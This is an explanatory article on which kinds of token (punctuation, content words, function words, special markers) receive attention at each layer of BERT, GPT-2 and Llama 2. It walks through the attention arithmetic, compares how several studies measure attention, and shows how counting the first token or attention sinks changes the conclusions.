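# Which Kinds of Token Receive Attention at Each Layer of a Transformer Language Model, and What This Shows About Where Meaning Is Processed

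## Transformers, attention weights and kinds of token

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words in a text. It uses attention, a calculation in which each position in the text draws different amounts of information from other positions. Researchers have asked which kinds of token (punctuation marks, nouns, small grammatical words) receive the most attention at each layer, and whether this shows where the network processes meaning. In *LayerCake*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported that punctuation receives most attention in Llama 2's early layers, while content words such as nouns and adjectives gain attention in the middle layers. They concluded that semantic reasoning takes place in those middle layers.

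### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A token is the unit of text a model works with: a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark, or a marker that the software adds. Most current models get their vocabulary of tokens from byte-pair encoding. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the field, describes the procedure: start from a small set of symbols, find a pair that often occurs together, make that pair a new entry, and repeat. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits every number into single digits, according to Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*. BERT, an earlier model from Google, uses a related method with 30,000 tokens, under which "scrolling" becomes "scroll" and "##ing", an example from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020). Splits of this kind are a minority. They affected about 8% of the words in the data of Clark,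 Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, and each step adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each position has its own residual stream, which at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. What one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

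The attention step moves information between positions, and the feed-forward step applies the same computation to each position separately. This division goes back to the original transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

Studies count depth differently, so the same number can refer to different depths. Wu and colleagues number the 32 layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 0 to 31, while many studies of BERT start at 1. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, count each layer's attention and feed-forward steps as separate blocks. The same Llama 2 model therefore has 64 blocks, and block 4 is the feed-forward step of the second layer.

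### How a head computes its weights

Each attention step contains several heads that run in parallel. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 in all, and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers; the figures appear in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025).

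At every position a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. (Current models first rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size.) The query belongs to the position that gathers information, the key and the value to the positions that supply it. To find how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, the head computes the dot product of the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$, divides it by $\sqrt{d}$, and passes the resulting scores through a function called softmax:

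$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, and the sum runs over all positions that $i$ may attend to. The division keeps scores from growing with $d$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would make the softmax's gradient almost zero.

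The head then adds up the value vectors, each in proportion to its weight:

$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

A final learned matrix, the output matrix, maps $o_i$ back to full length, and the model adds the results of all heads to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues point out that each head therefore performs two separable operations. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes. The attention weight describes only the first operation, so a head takes almost nothing from a token whose value vector is close to zero, even when the weight on that token is large.

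Suppose a text consists of four tokens: a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, "Paris", a comma and "France". The table uses invented scores to show one row of attention, the weights that "France" assigns. The last column repeats the calculation with the score of "Paris" raised from 1 to 2.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Weight after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.560 |
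| "Paris" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 0.206 |
| comma | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 0.206 |
| "France" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Sum | | 31.19 | 1 | 1 |

The comma's share falls from 0.237 to 0.206 although its score has not changed. Each row sums to 1, so when one token's share rises, the others together lose the same amount. A rising curve for content words in a graph of attention by layer may therefore mean that their scores went up, or only that the score of some dominant token went down.

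If all four scores were 10 lower, nothing in the text would match the query well, but the weights would be the same because the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A head must therefore distribute a total weight of 1 even when no token is relevant. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that on one simple task, this forces a head with nothing to contribute to put nearly all its weight on a fixed token. That token is an example of an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the weight from most positions whatever its meaning.

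Some newer designs relax the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax. If that constant is 1, the four weights in the example add up to about 0.0014 after the subtraction of 10, and the head outputs almost nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the open-weight gpt-oss models use a learned version, which lets a head give no attention to any token. Other designs use a gate to scale down the head's output after the weighted sum. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) treats this gate as a way to switch a head off without sending its attention to a placeholder. BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 use the ordinary softmax without any of these additions.

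### BERT and GPT-style models

BERT is trained to predict tokens that have been hidden, using the text on both sides, so each position can attend to every other. GPT-2 and Llama 2 are trained to predict the next token, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, made their base model the same size as the first GPT so that the two could be compared, and described the direction of attention as the critical difference. Left-only attention has since become the standard. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) names OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as models that use it.

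GPT-style models enforce this restriction with a mask that sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $\exp(-\infty)=0$, those positions get a weight of exactly zero. The first position can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, while the second divides its attention between two tokens and the third among three. In the four-token example, the BOS token can receive attention from all four positions, but "France" can receive it only from its own. An early token in Llama 2 thus has more chances to receive attention than a late one, regardless of its type, whereas in BERT every token can receive attention from every position.

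The two families also add different markers to the text. BERT's input starts with a [CLS] token, whose final vector is used as a summary of the whole input in classification tasks. Each segment ends with a [SEP] token, so an input of two texts contains two [SEP] tokens. Llama 2 puts a single BOS token at the start.

### What a position holds by the middle layers

Attention diagrams usually label each position with its token. This label is accurate in the first layer. From the second layer on, the vector at each position also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions, so a high weight on a comma's position is attention to that information as well as to the comma.

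Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They ran 408 short texts through the model, calculated how strongly a small change in each input token would alter the vector at each position and layer, and expressed each token's effect as a share of the total. A position's own token accounted for a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At the sixth layer, some other token had a larger effect than the position's own in 18% of cases. Most of the contribution from other tokens came from near neighbours, but the share from more distant tokens grew in the deeper layers.

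The label remains meaningful, though. When Brunner and colleagues trained a simple linear map to recover the original token from the last layer's vector, it picked the right one out of the sentence 93% of the time. In the middle layers of BERT, a comma's vector is still recognisable as a comma's, even though most of what shapes it comes from other tokens. Sensitivity to small changes is only an approximate measure of content, but *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) used a different measure and its result points the same way. It estimated the information in the vectors at a given position and found more at deeper layers.

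In GPT-style models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. A comma's vector, for example, can hold information about the words before it, but nothing about the words after it except what the model predicts. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) describes the vectors in these models as both storing context for later positions and predicting the next token. The BOS token has nothing before it, so at any given layer its vector is the same for every text, and attention to it can bring in no information about the text's words. BERT's [CLS] token also comes first, but it can draw on the whole input because BERT's attention runs in both directions. Findings about "the first token" in one family therefore do not carry over directly to the other.

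### Kinds of token

Four groups of tokens are enough for most studies of attention by token type. Punctuation consists of marks in the original text, such as commas, full stops and question marks. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Function words have a mainly grammatical role, such as articles, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs. Special tokens are markers that the software adds, such as [CLS], [SEP] and the BOS token.

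By this scheme, the question "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", which Wu and colleagues analyse, has four content words ("most", "popular", "sport", "Japan"), four function words ("what", "is", "the", "in") and one punctuation mark. Wu and colleagues divide it the same way but call content words "conceptual" and function words "functional". They have no separate group for special tokens and count the BOS token as punctuation, which can determine the result. In the row of weights for "France" above, punctuation has a share of 0.88 if it includes the BOS token and 0.24 if it does not, compared with 0.12 for the two content words. Other authors count punctuation among the function tokens.

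Some tokens fit none of the groups well. The piece "##ing" is the grammatical ending of a content word. Llama 2 splits a year into four single-digit tokens. A word like "round" can be a noun, a verb, an adjective or a preposition, so its label has to come from the sentence, not a word list.

### Three senses of "where"

The place where a model processes meaning can be described by layer, token position or component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between tracing a prediction to input elements, to internal representations and to parts of the model. The layer gives the depth, for instance layers 5 to 16 of 32. The position is that of the token in whose residual stream the processing happens: the noun itself, a later comma, or the final token, from which the model predicts the next word.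 The component is either an attention step or a feed-forward step.

Each attention weight belongs to one layer and connects two positions, so attention weights provide information about layers and positions. They give no direct information about the feed-forward steps, which process each position separately and make up a large part of the network. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, feed-forward steps hold 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters, and attention holds just under 1 billion. That model is an extreme case because each layer has 128 alternative feed-forward networks, only four of which run for any one token.

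Even for layers and positions, attention weights show where information moves, not where the model interprets it. Suppose the final position of the question about Japan gives "Japan" a high weight in layer 12. The feed-forward steps at "Japan" may have computed what the word refers to in earlier layers, with layer 12 only fetching the result. Or the fetched vector may still need processing by later steps at the final position. An earlier head may also have copied the information to the question mark, so the final position could get it through a weight that a researcher would count as attention to punctuation. A rise in attention to content words in the middle layers is compatible with each of these sequences, and they place the processing of meaning at different layers, positions and components.

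## How attention to a token type is measured

To find how much attention a model gives to nouns or commas, a researcher runs texts through it and saves the attention weights of every head in every layer. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb, determiner and so on, and the researcher groups these labels into types. For each attending position, the researcher sums the weights that fall on each type, then averages these sums over positions, heads and texts.

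"What is the most popular sport in Japan?" makes ten tokens if each word and the question mark are one token each and a BOS token comes first. In a left-only model, each head then has 55 weights above zero (1 + 2 + … + 10), so the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 produces 56,320 across all its heads. A text of 2,048 tokens produces about 2.1 billion. Models do not normally keep these weights. *ZipCache* (2024), a method for compressing the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens, explains that the widely used FlashAttention software computes each head's output in blocks and never stores the full set of weights. Obtaining them requires a slower calculation.

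Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, gave a formula for the share of a head's attention that goes to one part of speech:

$$P(\text{tag})=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(x_j)=\text{tag}]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $a_{ij}(x)$ is the attention weight $a_{ij}$ in text $x$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if token $x_j$ has the given tag and 0 otherwise. The numerator is the total attention to, say, nouns, and the denominator is the total attention to all tokens. Vig and Belinkov computed this ratio for each of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2, over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia.

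The formula pools all texts before dividing, so a long sentence counts for more than a short one. Wu and colleagues instead computed the proportions for each question and then averaged them. Other differences between studies matter more. The table compares four studies. In one of them, *Integral Transformer* (2025), Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues trained Llama-style models to test a new form of attention against the ordinary one.

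| Study | Model | Positions that attend | First token | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | all | [CLS] is a type of its own | shown separately |
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 | all | dropped | shown separately |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 2 | first answer token | counted as punctuation | one figure per layer |
| Kobyzev and colleagues | Llama-style, 1.2 billion parameters | all tokens of an answer | grouped with punctuation | mean and spread per layer |

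### Which positions attend

Suppose a left-only model has no preference and divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can see. At the last position of the question about Japan, the four content words together receive 40% of the attention, and so do the four function words. But averaged over all ten positions, content words receive 22% and function words 48%, because "What", "is" and "the" come early and more positions can attend to them. Researchers who sum over all positions could mistake this for a preference for function words.

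*ZipCache* gives a second reason why such sums favour early tokens, which is that the earliest positions divide their weight among fewer tokens. To correct the bias, it divides each token's total by the number of positions that can attend to it. *KVpop* (2026), another compression method, offers a similar correction as an option. In *ZipCache*'s example of one arithmetic problem given to Llama 3, the closing question ranked low by plain total but among the most important parts of the prompt after the correction.

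But the division does not correct for the short early rows. If each of ten tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, the first token's total is 29 times the last token's, and still about three times as large after the division. BERT does not have this problem because its tokens attend in both directions.

Wu and colleagues avoid it differently, by measuring attention from the first answer token only. That position can attend to every token of the question, so each has the same opportunity to receive attention. However, the result describes only that position, and others may attend quite differently.

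The description by Wu and colleagues also leaves unclear which position they measured attention from. A GPT-style model predicts "Baseball", the first answer token in this example, at the last position of the prompt. "Attention from the first answer token" could mean the weights at that position or at the next one, where "Baseball" is the input. If they used the last position of the prompt, the attending token was probably a punctuation mark, and any weight it gave to itself counted as attention to punctuation.

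Kobyzev and colleagues placed a candidate answer after each question and measured attention from all of the answer's tokens. These tokens can attend to the entire question, but the later ones can also attend to earlier parts of the answer. The study used 1,600 examples, 200 from each of eight benchmarks.

### Averaging over heads

An average over heads can hide heads that behave very differently. Nouns received 21% of attention on average across the heads of GPT-2, but 43% in one head that Vig and Belinkov single out. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) reports a more extreme case in a BERT-style model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name, a description and a marker token at which the model computes the option's score. The markers gave about 5% of their attention to their own option's name on average, but 74.8% in one head.

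If a plot averages a layer's heads into a single curve, a reader cannot tell whether every head attends a little to content words or a few heads attend a lot. Kobyzev and colleagues plot the standard deviation across heads as a band around each curve, which at least shows how much the heads differ. An average also counts all heads equally, although some add much less to the residual stream than others.

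### Tags and split words

Taggers label words, and researchers decide how to group the labels. Wu and colleagues list punctuation marks by hand, then pick out function words: prepositions, determiners, conjunctions, modal verbs, pronouns, question words and forms of "be". They count everything else, including numbers, as conceptual. Kobyzev and colleagues put numbers in a separate group with symbols and interjections. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), which compares content and function words using a measure other than attention weights, counts numbers and interjections as content words and leaves out punctuation. A year split into four digit tokens therefore adds four content tokens under some schemes and none under others.

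The prompt format also adds tokens. Wu and colleagues classify the letter "Q" that introduces each question in the TruthfulQA benchmark as a function word. The examples in Kobyzev and colleagues contain markers around a general instruction, and these count in the same group as punctuation, so that group's share partly depends on how many markers the template contains.

Models also split some words into pieces that the tagger labels as a single word. Vig and Belinkov gave each piece the tag of the whole word. To get attention weights between words, Clark and colleagues added the attention to a word's pieces and averaged the attention from them. If "scroll" receives 0.05 and "##ing" receives 0.03, then "scrolling" receives 0.08. The weights from each piece sum to 1, so averaging the two sets keeps the total at 1, whereas adding them would make it 2.

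Joining the pieces of a split word does not change a position's total attention to verbs, but it changes the average attention per word. If a position spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, an unsplit word gets 1% and a word in two pieces gets 2%. Splits mostly affect long or rare words, which tend to be content words, so content words appear to receive slightly more attention in a per-word average than in a per-token average.

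### Total share and share per token

A type can receive a large share of attention just because it is common. One remedy is to divide the share by the number of tokens of that type, which gives the average per token. Another is to compare it with a frequency baseline, the share the type would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. Clark and colleagues used such a baseline for [SEP], which occurs twice in most of their 128-token texts. Even attention would give it about 1.6%, but its share in some layers of BERT was over half.

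The study by Khan and colleagues shows how a baseline can change the interpretation of attention totals. In their model's middle layers, the question received 27.4% of the markers' attention on average, and the text that the question was about received 24.2% in layer 12. These totals are similar, but the question made up only 14.9% of the tokens and the text 38.5%. The question therefore got 1.8 times the attention it would have received if attention were spread evenly over all tokens, and the text got about 0.6 times.

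When attention from all positions in a left-only model is counted, the baseline has to assume that each position attends evenly to the tokens available to it, as in the calculation that gave 22% and 48% above. A type's frequency in the corpus is the wrong baseline in this case.

### The first token

The largest differences come from the treatment of the first token. In an invented row of weights for the last position of "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", the BOS token receives 0.70, the question mark 0.04, the four content words 0.20 in total, and the four function words 0.06 in total. The table shows the shares under two conventions, with the ratio to an even share beside each. Dropping BOS means dividing the other weights by their sum, 0.30, so that they add up to 1 again.

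| Type | Share, BOS as punctuation | Ratio to even share | Share, BOS dropped | Ratio to even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 74% | 3.7 | 13% | 1.2 |
| Content words | 20% | 0.5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| Function words | 6% | 0.15 | 20% | 0.45 |

For the same model and weights, punctuation gets the most attention under one convention and content words get the most under the other. The choice also affects comparisons between layers. Suppose that in the next layer the weight on BOS falls to 0.40 and all the other weights double. The share of content words rises from 20% to 40% if BOS counts as punctuation, but stays at 67% if BOS is dropped. Dropping BOS better shows whether attention has shifted toward content words relative to other words, while including it better shows how much of the head's total attention content words get.

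Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token of each sentence because they considered it uninformative. That token received 57% of all attention on average and over 97% in some heads. They did not rescale each position's remaining weights to sum to 1 before applying their formula, which can change the result when positions give different amounts of attention to the first token. Suppose one position gives 0.90 to the first token and 0.10 to nouns, while another gives 0.10 to the first token, 0.10 to nouns and 0.80 to other words. Their formula pools the remaining attention, so nouns get a 20% share. Rescaling each position first gives nouns 100% and 11%, an average of 56%. The average is higher because rescaling gives both positions equal weight, while pooling gives less weight to positions with little remaining attention.

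Dropping the first token also affects a related measure, the share of attention that comes *from* each part of speech. If every row sums to 1, this share equals the part of speech's frequency in the corpus. Vig and Belinkov found that the share was close to the frequency in GPT-2's first layers, where little attention goes to the first token. In deeper layers, the share differs from the frequency only because some parts of speech give more attention to the first token than others do.

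### Softmax applied to the shares

For each head, Kobyzev and colleagues average the attention to four groups: special tokens and punctuation, content words, function words, and everything else. To compare models, they add a step that passes the four averages through a softmax so that they sum to 1. This compresses the differences between groups. Some of the models can have negative attention weights, which the softmax turns into positive shares.

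In an ordinary transformer the four averages already sum to 1, because each row of weights does. A group that receives all the attention then ends up with

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+3e^0}=\frac{2.718}{5.718}\approx 47.5\%$$

and the three groups that receive nothing end up with 17.5% each. No share can fall outside this range. Applied to the invented row above, with BOS counted as punctuation, the softmax turns 74%, 20%, 6% and 0% into 39%, 23%, 20% and 19%. The order of the groups is unchanged, so such a graph can still show which type gets most attention. Its values are not percentages of attention, though, and nobody should compare them with the shares in the other three studies. A group at 19% may have received no attention at all.

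### Entropy, distance and variability

Researchers use separate measures for how many tokens received the attention, how far away they were, and whether the head responded to the words at all, because the share of attention a token type receives does not show any of these.

Attention entropy measures how widely a position spreads its attention:

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\ln a_{ij}$$

The entropy $H_i$ is 0 when one token gets all the attention and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens get equal weights, so $e^{H_i}$ can be read as an effective number of tokens. If the content words in the invented row have equal weights, and the function words do too, the entropy is 1.23, equivalent to an even spread over 3.4 tokens. Without BOS, it rises to 2.06, equivalent to 7.9 tokens out of nine. The same head therefore looks focused or diffuse depending on whether the first token is counted. Vig and Belinkov drop that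 token and rescale the other weights. They also exclude positions that give it more than 90% of their attention, because rescaling would give the small remainder too much influence.

In left-only models, the maximum entropy grows along the text because later positions can attend to more tokens. Kobyzev and colleagues therefore use only the last token of the answer. They compute the entropy of each head before averaging. Averaging the weights first can give a different result. For example, if two heads each attend to only one token, and not the same one, both have an entropy of 0, but the average of their weights has an entropy of 0.69.

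Attention distance is the average number of tokens between the attending position and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}(x)}$$

For the invented row, the average distance is 7.3 tokens with BOS and 3.3 without. Distance helps to distinguish heads that attend to nearby words from heads that retrieve information from far back. Diffuse heads tend to have long distances, and Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.61 between entropy and distance across GPT-2's heads. But the head with the longest average distance, 14.2 tokens, had an entropy of only 0.41. It attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which were often far apart.

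Attention variability measures how much a head's weights change from one text to another:

$$V=\frac{\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}|a_{ij}(x)-\bar a_{ij}|}{2\sum_x\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $\bar a_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all texts. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence to have enough data for every position. A head that always attends to the previous token has variability near 0, because its weights don't depend on the words. Variability approaches 1 when a head concentrates on a different position in each text.

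One head in GPT-2 had a variability of 0.004 and attended almost entirely to the previous token. It also had the largest share of attention between grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object, of any head. That share was 42%, because 42% of neighbouring tokens in the corpus were related in this way. Shares by token type have the same weakness. If such a head gives a third of its attention to nouns, that only means a third of the tokens it attends to are nouns.

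## What BERT and GPT-2 attend to at each layer

Research on attention by token type and depth largely goes back to three studies from 2019, two of BERT and one of GPT-2. All three used 12-layer models, but the BERT studies number the layers from 1 while the GPT-2 study numbers them from 0.

### BERT before fine-tuning

Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 random Wikipedia passages, each of two consecutive paragraphs, through BERT and computed each head's average attention to [CLS], to [SEP], and to full stops and commas. Heads attend mainly to [CLS] in the early layers, to [SEP] in the middle layers, and to full stops and commas in the deep layers. These few tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention.

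[SEP] receives over half of all attention in layers 6 to 10. A second BERT model, trained on lower-case text, shows a similar pattern, so this is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function does not apply. [SEP] gives more than 90% of its own attention to itself and the other [SEP], and so gathers very little from its paragraph. It is therefore unlikely to hold a summary of the paragraph for other tokens to read.

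Many heads in the early layers respond to position more than to words. Five heads, all in the first six layers, put more than half of their attention on the next token, and four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than half on the previous token. Some heads in the first layer spread their attention so widely that no single word receives more than about 10%, so their output is close to an average over the whole passage.

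### Heads that follow grammar

Clark and colleagues also found heads that link words by grammatical relation. They used newspaper text in which linguists had marked, for each word, the word it depends on. For example, a determiner depends on its noun, and a direct object depends on its verb. For each head and word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with those of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word to the right. The table shows the best head for some relations.

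| Relation | Layer | Head's accuracy | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to its noun | 8 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 8 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 4 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition to its object | 9 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifier to its noun | 4 | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject to its verb | 8 | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 7 | 34.5% | 26.3% |

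Although BERT was not trained to find direct objects, its best head for them is more than twice as accurate as the fixed-distance rule. The best head for noun modifiers hardly improves on the rule, and no single head does well on all relations. BERT's grammatical information is spread over many heads. A small classifier that combined the weights of all the heads found the right word 61% of the time, and 77% when it also received vectors for the words themselves. The second classifier reached only 30% when it used attention from a network whose layers had random weights.

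Another head, in layer 5, links expressions that refer to the same person or thing. For 65% of these expressions, the candidate it attended to most was a correct earlier mention. Matching identical words was right for 52%, and a rule-based system that applies four tests in turn was right for 69%. This task depends more on meaning than finding a determiner's noun does, because it can require matching "the president" with "the leader".

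Most of these heads are in the layers where [SEP] receives the bulk of the attention. Layer 8 contains the best heads for determiners, objects and subjects, yet a graph of its average attention by token type would show mostly attention to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues excluded [CLS] and [SEP] when identifying each head's prediction, but report that this made little difference for most heads. A specialised head can therefore give most of its attention to the right word where its relation applies and to [SEP] elsewhere. Its average attention over all positions is then a poor guide to what it does where the relation applies.

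### BERT after fine-tuning

BERT may attend to markers only because its original training does little to encourage attention to anything more specific. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, tested this by training the model further on seven language tasks, including sentiment classification and deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. They expected that training on a task might increase attention to the words that matter for it, such as negation words.

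On all seven tasks, the markers still received the most attention, with earlier layers attending to [CLS] and later layers to [SEP]. Some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects after training on three of the tasks, and to negation words after training on a fourth, but these weights were negligible compared with those on the markers. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the strong attention to markers comes from BERT's original training rather than from reasoning about the task.

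Their measure makes content words look less important than a total share would. When a text contained several tokens of a type, they recorded only the one with the most attention. If ten nouns each receive 3% of a head's attention, they record 3% rather than the total of 30%. The result shows that no single noun receives nearly as much attention as [SEP], but nouns as a class could still receive a large share.

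The late attention to [SEP] need not conflict with the finding that deep heads attend to full stops and commas, because Kovaleva and colleagues did not include punctuation in this comparison. They separately measured what [CLS] attends to in the last layer, whose output is used to produce the model's answer. [SEP] received the most attention in four tasks, and punctuation marks did in the other three.

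To estimate how many heads might respond to linguistic structure, they sorted about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. In the maps with a fixed pattern, attention went to markers or neighbouring tokens, or was spread evenly within one of two sentences. Depending on the task, between 32% and 61% of the maps had no such pattern. These percentages are upper limits on the share that reflects linguistic structure, because an irregular map need not follow any linguistic relation. Only two of the 144 heads stood out in a search for one kind of semantic relation in BERT before fine-tuning. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both connect "agitated" with "he", the person who has the emotion.

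Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (*What are you sinking?*, 2025) found the same order of markers using other methods. In both BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model of similar design, attention moves from the start marker in early layers to the end marker in deeper ones.

### GPT-2

In GPT-2, the first token of the sentence has the role that [CLS] and [SEP] have in BERT. Vig and Belinkov measured 57% of attention going to it in the small version, mainly from heads beyond the initial layers. The largest version, GPT2-XL, shows the same tendency. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that 77% of its heads give the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. The figure was still 70% when random tokens replaced real text.

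When attention to the first token is excluded, different parts of speech are prominent at different depths. The five heads that give the largest share of their attention to determiners, such as "the" and "a", are all in the first four layers, while the five that give the largest share to proper nouns are all in the last three. Vig and Belinkov suggest that recognising a name may require the wider context available in deeper layers.

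Specialised heads are common. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gives it more than twice the average share of attention. The head that gives nouns 43% of its attention, excluding attention to the first token, is in layer 9, the tenth of twelve. If this head gave the first token the average 57%, nouns would receive about 18% of its total attention.

Sentences that produced very high weights show what some deep heads do. One connects a comma with the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", which helps the model predict the state or country that follows. Because the comma is gathering information here, a graph of attention *to* punctuation would not include this head's activity. Another head connects the letters of an acronym with the phrase they stand for, and tends to attend to the word that supplies the next letter. A third connects the end of a long noun phrase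 with its main noun, which helps the model predict the coming verb.

Vig and Belinkov also measured how much attention connects words in a grammatical relation, and found the largest proportion in the middle layers, specifically layers 2 to 4 (the third to fifth of twelve). Attention also covers the shortest distances in these layers, and grammatical relations become rarer with distance. They connect 42% of neighbouring tokens, but only 7% of tokens five apart and 2% of tokens ten apart. Across heads, the correlation between attention distance and the proportion of attention connecting grammatically related words was −0.73. The study compared these proportions with those for token pairs at any distance, so the high scores may only reflect attention to nearby tokens. The fixed-distance rule used for BERT controls for this. The evidence for grammar in particular BERT heads is stronger than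 the evidence for a grammatical stage in GPT-2's middle layers.

### Function words in small trained models

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, trained new models the size of GPT-2 small on about 76 million words of Wikipedia. They trained some on ordinary English and others on altered versions. In one version, function words stayed in place but their identities were shuffled, so that "the" no longer signalled a noun. They counted 116 determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliaries as function words, and left out pronouns.

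For each attention head, Yang and colleagues took every word in a set of test sentences and found the other word with the strongest attention link to it in either direction. The head's score was the proportion of cases in which this other word was a function word. They picked the highest-scoring head for each grammatical category in the test. In the ordinary-English model they show in most detail, a few heads, mainly in layers 3 and 4, scored highest in most categories. When the training text disrupted the grammatical role or position of function words, the top scores were spread over more heads.

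The contrast seen in this one model does not hold in every training run. Yang and colleagues trained each kind of model three times from different random starting points and reported the entropy of the distribution of top heads. Those entropies correspond to about 6, 4 and 13 effective heads for the models trained on ordinary English, and about 11, 13 and 14 for those trained on text with shuffled function words. Two of the three ordinary models were strongly concentrated, and the third hardly differed from the shuffled ones.

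The score also does not measure shares of attention. If "sport" gives most of its attention to the first token, a little to "the", and less to every other word, its strongest link can still be with "the". The method counts links in both directions, so a head in which "the" attends to "sport" also scores. These results are consistent with GPT-2's determiner heads being in early layers, but they cannot show how much attention function words receive in total.

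A word that receives little attention may still be important. A model trained and tested on text without function words chose the grammatical sentence in a pair 60.7% of the time, compared with 72.7% for one trained and tested on ordinary English. When Yang and colleagues deleted function words only during testing, the model trained on ordinary English lost more accuracy than any of the other models. Blocking attention to and from function words had a smaller and less consistent effect, perhaps partly because their positions remained in the sentence.

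### Why BERT's order differs from Llama 2's

In BERT, attention to full stops and commas is strongest in the deep layers. Wu and colleagues reported the reverse for Llama 2, where punctuation receives more attention than other kinds of token in layers 0 to 4 of 32. Relative to the model's total depth, these layers roughly match BERT's first two.

Some of this reversal comes from counting Llama 2's BOS token as punctuation. If BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] also counted, punctuation's share of BERT's attention would probably be high through most of the network, first because of [CLS], then [SEP], then full stops and commas, and the late peak would no longer stand out. The texts also differ. The BERT figures are averages over all positions in long encyclopedia passages, while the Llama 2 figures describe one position after a short question, which may contain only one punctuation mark.

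The models also differ in their use of special tokens, which affects which tokens receive most attention. [CLS] and [SEP] are in every BERT input and are never masked during training. Clark and colleagues thought this might be why BERT treats them differently, and noted that full stops and commas are the most common tokens other than "the". Later experiments support the idea that a token's constant presence matters. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* describes small Llama-style models trained with one fixed token in the second or third position of every text. Their attention sink formed on that token instead of the first.

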